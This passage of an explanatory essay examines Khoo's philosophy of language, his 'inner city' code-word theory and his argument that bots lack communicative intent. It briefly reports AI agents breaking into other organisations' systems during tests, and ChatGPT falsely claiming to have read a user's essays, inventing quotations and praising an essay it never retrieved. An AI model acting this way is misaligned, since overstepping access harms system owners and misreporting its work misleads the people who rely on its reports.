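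In *New Horizons for a Theory of Epistemic Modals* (2019), Khoo and Phillips accept that relativists can say this, so they design a test that doesn't depend on whose evidence counts. One inspector has evidence suggesting that Tony died at the docks, and another has camera footage proving that he didn't. In one version, the first says that Tony could have died there and the second says that he couldn't have. In another, both watch the Chief of Police say on television that Tony could have died there. The first inspector says, "What the Chief said is true," and the second says that it is false.

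The 240 participants, divided among six versions, rated whether at least one inspector's claim must be false. Orthodox relativists have to say yes both when the inspectors make their own claims and when they assess the Chief's. Contextualists can say no in the first version but not in the second, where one inspector calls the Chief's claim true and the other calls it false. The results fit neither theory. The average rating across these two versions was 4.38, with no significant difference between them, compared with 5.96 when the claims were simply that Tony died or didn't die at the docks.

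Khoo and Phillips suggest that the Chief may have been talking about the best available evidence, which differs between the two inspectors' situations. On that reading, both inspectors can be right if calling a claim true means calling it true in your own situation. If the Chief was talking only about what he himself knew, one of them must be wrong. A mixture of the two readings would explain an average near the middle, but it would also explain many other averages, so a better test would push participants towards one reading and see whether their answers change.

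### Claims about taste

In "Quasi Indexicals" (2018; abstract on PhilPeople), Khoo discusses sentences that one person can assert and another deny without either claim having to be false. "*The Shining* is scary" seems to be an example. Khoo points out in "Judging for ourselves" (2025) that someone who says this also conveys that they have seen the film and judged it.

In "Uncertainty in the absence of fact" (2026), Khoo goes further than in his earlier work, arguing that claims about what is scary or tasty are non-factual. In the paper with Knobe, he took no position on whether there are moral facts, since their argument concerned only the meaning of moral words. But his "she finds it ..." test may also cover some moral claims, since "I find it wrong to eat meat" is passable English, though "might" doesn't fit the frame.

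### Does "inner city" have a hidden meaning?

*Code words in political discourse* (Khoo 2017) begins with an experiment that Ismail White published in 2007. White wrote four versions of a news story about a debate in Congress in which a Democrat defends food stamps. Each version described the families who benefit differently, as African American, "inner city", poor, or simply working Americans. White also measured racial prejudice by asking how well words such as "hardworking" and "lazy" described Black people and white people.

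Among white participants, prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version. In that version, the most prejudiced participants were less than half as supportive of increased spending as the least prejudiced, other things being equal. The phrase "inner city" had more effect than naming African Americans.

In 2001, Tali Mendelberg explained effects like this by proposing that most Americans accept a norm of racial equality and don't want to seem racist, even to themselves. A coded appeal lets them act on prejudice while telling themselves and others that they are worried about crime or spending. Khoo reads Mendelberg as holding that this works because "inner city" has a racial sense and a non-racial one, so people can always claim to have had the innocent sense in mind. She told him, however, that she thinks the term has a single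 meaning, which includes being mostly African American.

Jason Stanley (2015) compares code words to "stopped" in "John stopped smoking". The main point is that John doesn't smoke now, but the sentence also conveys in the background that he used to. Similarly, a speaker who mentions the "inner city" makes a point about urban areas but also conveys something about race in the background, which listeners tend to accept without discussion. If accused of prejudice, the speaker can point to the main claim, which has nothing to do with race.

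Khoo rejects both views because "inner city" fails the usual tests for such meanings. "Funny" has two senses, so a funny man can fail to be humorous. But calling someone an inner-city pastor who lives and works in the suburbs sounds contradictory, which it shouldn't if "inner city" could just mean "poor and African American". You can also say that food stamps help many inner-city families, most of whom are white, whereas you can't say that John stopped smoking but never smoked. The food stamps sentence also counts against Mendelberg's single meaning.

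In Khoo's view, "inner city" has no racial meaning. A politician might say that food stamps will mainly help inner-city families. Listeners who already believe that the inner city is mostly poor and African American infer, perhaps without noticing, that they will mainly help poor African Americans. If these listeners oppose food stamps, they can deny that race had anything to do with it, because nobody mentioned race. The politician can also deny that race was involved, and may be sincere, since listeners will draw the inference whatever the politician intended.

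When Congressman Paul Ryan blamed poverty on a culture of not working "in our inner cities", Congresswoman Barbara Lee said he really meant "black". Ryan replied that his comment had nothing to do with race. Khoo thinks Lee should have said that almost everyone would hear it as a comment about Black neighbourhoods, whether Ryan wanted them to or not. Ryan couldn't have answered that by describing his intentions.

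Khoo admits that the evidence doesn't yet show whether people make an inference from "inner city" or whether the phrase just calls up racial associations. If it is association, he suggests, flashing the phrase on a screen too briefly to read should have a similar effect. He also considers an experiment that replaces the phrase with "densely populated, high crime, urban areas". If the effect disappeared, he would say that people can hold different beliefs about the same places depending on how they think of them. That may be true, but then neither result of this experiment could count against his theory.

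### Openly racist appeals

In *When Code Words Aren't Coded*, O'Donnell (2020) objects that politicians now often make racial appeals without any code. He gives the example of Newt Gingrich, who had said that Black Americans should demand jobs, not food stamps. When a moderator at a 2012 Republican debate asked whether he could see that this was insulting, Gingrich said no, and the audience gave him an ovation. Deniability can't explain the success of an appeal that mentions race outright.

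O'Donnell also cites evidence that explicit racial appeals work. In a study of 6,300 people that Huber and Lapinski reported in 2006 and 2008, white participants were more likely to regard explicit appeals as illegitimate than implicit ones, but both kinds affected their views on welfare and affirmative action equally. Huber and Lapinski pointed out that much of Mendelberg's evidence came from about 200 people in Michigan, nearly half of whom had done some postgraduate study. In 2010, Hutchings and colleagues found that support for Confederate symbols in Georgia fell only moderately when people read about Klansmen and neo-Nazis defending the flag.

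These findings don't directly contradict White's, because the congressman in White's study named African Americans while defending food stamps, whereas Huber and Lapinski's explicit appeals attached negative stereotypes to Black people. But the findings weaken part of Khoo's explanation. Inference alone doesn't explain why "inner city" had more effect than "African American", so Khoo relies on Mendelberg's norm. If many voters don't feel bound by that norm, they have less need for an excuse.

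O'Donnell allows that Khoo's theory may be right about some words, but objects that it lumps together words that work differently. Among some audiences, he argues, "thug" and "criminal alien" have come to refer to racial groups, and listeners understand them that way without having to infer it. Khoo's tests can't settle this, because they rest on how the sentences sound to Khoo. He acknowledges in a footnote that the judgements that matter are those of people like White's prejudiced participants, and he assumes that they speak the same language as he does. He could check this with a survey like the ones he ran on "might" and "wrong".

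## What did Khoo argue about GPT-3, and does the argument hold?

On 30 July 2020, the philosophy news site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of nine short essays. The contributors wrote at very short notice, and the guest editor, Annette Zimmermann, presented the essays as brief thoughts to start a discussion. Khoo's essay, "What Bots Can Teach Us about Free Speech", is less than a thousand words long.

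Khoo doesn't explain in the essay how he came to write about bots. Zimmermann says only that the contributors drew on their research interests. Khoo had already published his article on code words, but the *Handbook* and *The Meaning of If* came later.

### From parrots to political spending

Khoo is worried about "armies of troll bots" that swamp online discussion with fabricated news and bad-faith arguments. He thinks that governments should regulate such campaigns, perhaps even outlaw them, and that people who value free speech should agree. He argues as follows:

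1. Free speech protects the act of communicating thoughts and ideas to others. Making speech-like sounds isn't enough.
2. Bots don't communicate, any more than parrots do. They have no communicative intentions, and they don't know what thoughts their words express. So their output isn't protected speech.
3. A bot may still be a megaphone for the person who gives it its task, in which case restricting the bot might restrict that person's speech.
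4. But free speech matters because it secures a working marketplace of ideas, where people can discuss unpopular opinions openly and so have the best chance of finding the truth together.
5. The marketplace works only if people can hear sincere speakers and take them seriously. Mobs of bots can prevent this by spreading misinformation or derailing conversations.
6. So the very reason for protecting free speech is a reason to regulate such bots, even if they are megaphones.
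7. Spending large sums on misleading political advertisements is not relevantly different, so governments should regulate that too.

The last step conflicts with *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent political spending by corporations and unions. Khoo grants that computing power is like money here, so if people may spend what they like to spread their views, they may also use bots. But he thinks bots show what is wrong with both freedoms.

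He also distinguishes his argument from the reasoning in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce*, which *Citizens United* overturned. He takes the *Austin* reasoning to be about fairness. Suppose a billionaire buys a hundred times as much advertising as her opponents, but all of it is accurate and her opponents still get a full hearing. That may be unfair, but Khoo's argument gives no reason to regulate it, because the discussion still works.

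### Do a chatbot's words mean anything?

The claim that bots don't communicate was easy to accept for GPT-3, because it is hard to say what thought such a system could be trying to share. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in the Daily Nous symposium that if you prompted it as Sarah, who likes science, it would call itself Sarah and praise science, but if you prompted it as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, it would call itself Bob and criticize science.

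Philosophers have since debated a stronger claim, that the words language models produce are themselves meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, begin with an example in which Sita mistakes a cricket bat for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". They think most people would call her remark false because she meant the animal, even though there is a cricket bat in the window. They argue that the meaning of all words depends on speakers' attitudes in a similar way, since the same marks could belong to countless possible languages. Speakers needn't be able to put these attitudes into words. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models lack even attitudes of this kind, because engineers train the models only to predict which fragments of text follow which.

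In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) reply that people's words often mean something other than what they intended. A doctor wants to remind his child about a school test but accidentally sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. Similarly, a quiz contestant who means to say "cats" but says that rats belong to the cat family has said something false and loses the point.

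On Stone and Stojnić's view, whether a sentence is real English depends on which words the process of producing it selects, and whether those words trace back through earlier uses to when someone coined them. A chatbot can produce real English sentences, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

Stone and Stojnić also have an answer to one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main arguments, that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the input. The network then adjusts its representation of each word to fit the words around it, so it represents "racket" differently near "tennis" than near "din". This doesn't show that the model intends either sense, but Stone and Stojnić don't need it to.

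Khoo's argument doesn't depend on who is right about this. When he says that bots don't know what thoughts their symbols express, he assumes that the symbols express something. Stone and Stojnić give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. They thank Khoo as a commentator on their work but don't record what he said.

Khoo's other reason for denying that bots communicate, that they don't know what their words express, is less secure. Mandelkern and a colleague argued in 2024 that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she knows nothing else about him. Gödel actually proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it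 for him. Language models get names from such people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy defers to her source, which they think requires an intention that models can't have. If that is the best answer, Khoo's argument depends on models' lack of intentions, and their ignorance adds little to it.

### Do today's agents have intentions?

Companies now connect language models to software tools so they can carry out tasks as agents. In August 2026, the technology site Techdirt discussed reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, while pursuing goals people had set them. If an agent needs a password to continue and messages its user to ask for one, it does so because a user who understands the message is likely to supply the password. That looks much more like a communicative intention than anything GPT-3 did.

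Stone and Stojnić argue that adding tools and step-by-step reasoning to a model would only make it harder to attribute intentions to it. These additions constrain what the model produces, they say, but the same learned scoring of outputs, based on human raters' preferences, still guides the choice. But how a system was trained doesn't settle what it does now. Natural selection didn't shape human brains for communication as such, and people still have intentions. Whether a system has them depends on whether it represents what its user knows and writes in order to change what the user knows.

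David Chalmers allowed for something like this in the symposium. He thought that GPT-3 didn't look much like an agent but might become an engine for many agents, which people would have to assess separately. Khoo's premise is plausible for GPT-3, but his essay doesn't give the argument needed to extend it to the agents of 2026.

### Protecting the listener

Even if bots don't communicate, their output may still deserve protection. A US court faced this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a teenage boy who killed himself after interacting with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia argued much as Khoo had. She said the company had to show an intention behind the chatbot's words and hadn't done so. The company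 replied that the court didn't need to decide whether anyone intended a particular message.

The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that the defence also quoted Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Citizens United*, where he says that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. The defence therefore found an answer to Khoo's starting premise in the decision he rejects at the end of his essay.

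In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But according to the Free Speech Center, she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". The free-speech organisation FIRE filed a brief arguing that she had failed to appreciate what her decision meant for free speech.

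The parties later settled. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) reported in July that courts had still given no definitive guidance. In another case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

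Khoo's essay is about what deserves protection, so a court ruling couldn't refute it. But the users' right to receive information is a problem for him, because his own account of why free speech matters supports that right. If the marketplace of ideas is valuable because it helps people find the truth, then text can be valuable to them whether or not anyone intended it. If a government forbade chatbots to produce arguments against its foreign policy, the ban would plainly damage the marketplace. Yet if only speakers matter, a citizen who asked for those arguments and got nothing would have no free-speech complaint.

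### The person behind the bot

Most of Khoo's argument still holds if bots do communicate, or if their output deserves protection for the sake of listeners. He allows that regulating bots may restrict their users' speech, and argues that protecting the marketplace of ideas justifies it anyway. But he would no longer have a reason to treat bots differently from people. Human trolls also derail discussions, for example by "sea-lioning", which means pestering someone with polite requests for evidence while ignoring the answers. If governments may restrict speech because it drives sincere speakers away, they may restrict trolls too, and Khoo would have to say which human speech governments may not restrict.

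The comparison with a megaphone also fits some bots better than others. If you write a post and use software to publish it from a thousand accounts, the software only amplifies your words. If you tell a bot to attack a bill in every forum it can find, you may never read what it produces, and you might not even understand its arguments. At most you have communicated that you oppose the bill, so a rule against such bots restricts your speech less than a rule against your own posts would.

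Hacking law raises a similar question about who is acting. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2026 that when an AI agent connects to a computer, a person "accesses" the computer, not the agent. But it can be hard to tell which person. The ruling wasn't about speech, but a court that treated bots as megaphones would have the same difficulty whenever one person builds the bot, another gives it a task and neither chooses its words.

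### Do bots drive people out?

Khoo offers no evidence that bots keep sincere speakers from being heard, though others shared his concern. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Language Generating AI Is a Free Speech Nightmare*, which appeared soon after GPT-3's release, warned that convincing machine-written text could enable what the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci calls "modern censorship".

To show that this has happened, Khoo needs evidence that when bots arrive, sincere people post less, get fewer serious replies or leave. Counting bots wouldn't show this, and neither would an experiment in which chatbots changed people's political opinions. Someone who changes her mind after reading a good argument has not lost her voice, and the marketplace may have worked as it should.

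This could also happen another way. In her symposium essay, Regina Rini imagines a time when people online can't distinguish you from a machine and don't care whether there is any "you" at all. Khoo says the marketplace fails when false beliefs about some speakers, such as that they are untrustworthy, keep others from taking them seriously. The false belief that a speaker is probably a bot could come to have this effect, and people could hold it about anyone.

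Even if bots do this damage, regulating them might do more. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide which outputs to allow. This is a serious objection to a ban on misinformation by bots, since officials would have to decide what is true, but a weaker one to a limit on how many accounts one person may run. Khoo doesn't choose between such rules, and some would hurt the people he wants to protect. For example, a broad ban on machine-written posts would exclude a recent immigrant who uses a chatbot to draft her posts because her English is poor, even though her assertions are sincere.

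Khoo's argument is weaker when he extends it from bots to political advertising. Viewers generally know when they are watching an advertisement, whereas a bot that poses as a voter joins the conversation, where it can waste people's time and make one person's opinion look like that of thousands. His argument would also apply to an advertising campaign that shut people out of the conversation, for instance by convincing viewers that some group always lies. But this supports limits only on campaigns that have such effects, and Khoo concludes that governments ought to regulate spending on political advertisements in general.

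### What follows about trust

Khoo's essay does not discuss when to trust a model's answers, and his claim that bots don't communicate implies little about that question. You can learn the time from a clock, which doesn't communicate either. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models can't make assertions because they can't have the kind of respect for a conversational partner that cooperation requires. But Almotahari suggests that they might still transmit knowledge as reliable clocks do.

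Philosophers who think that chatbots' words are meaningless can still agree that people learn from them. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) gives the example of a user who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou". In Mallory's view, treating this as speech is a kind of make-believe, but users still learn what the capital is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye likewise hold that people can gain knowledge by reading a chatbot's output as if a competent speaker had produced it.

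An answer can be meaningful but worthless. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word", and it quoted lines she had never written. She could tell that the reply was false because its meaning was clear.

If Khoo is right, though, you can't rely on a chatbot in quite the way you rely on a friend. When a friend tells you that your keys are in the car, you can count on her honesty as well as her eyesight. A bot that doesn't communicate is neither honest nor dishonest, so you can only consider how reliable it is and whether you can check the answer.

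This matters especially for claims about taste, which Khoo thinks convey that the speaker has judged the thing at first hand. ChatGPT called one of Guinzburg's essays "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. Even if a good editor would have said the same, ChatGPT's praise would not have been based on a first-hand judgement.
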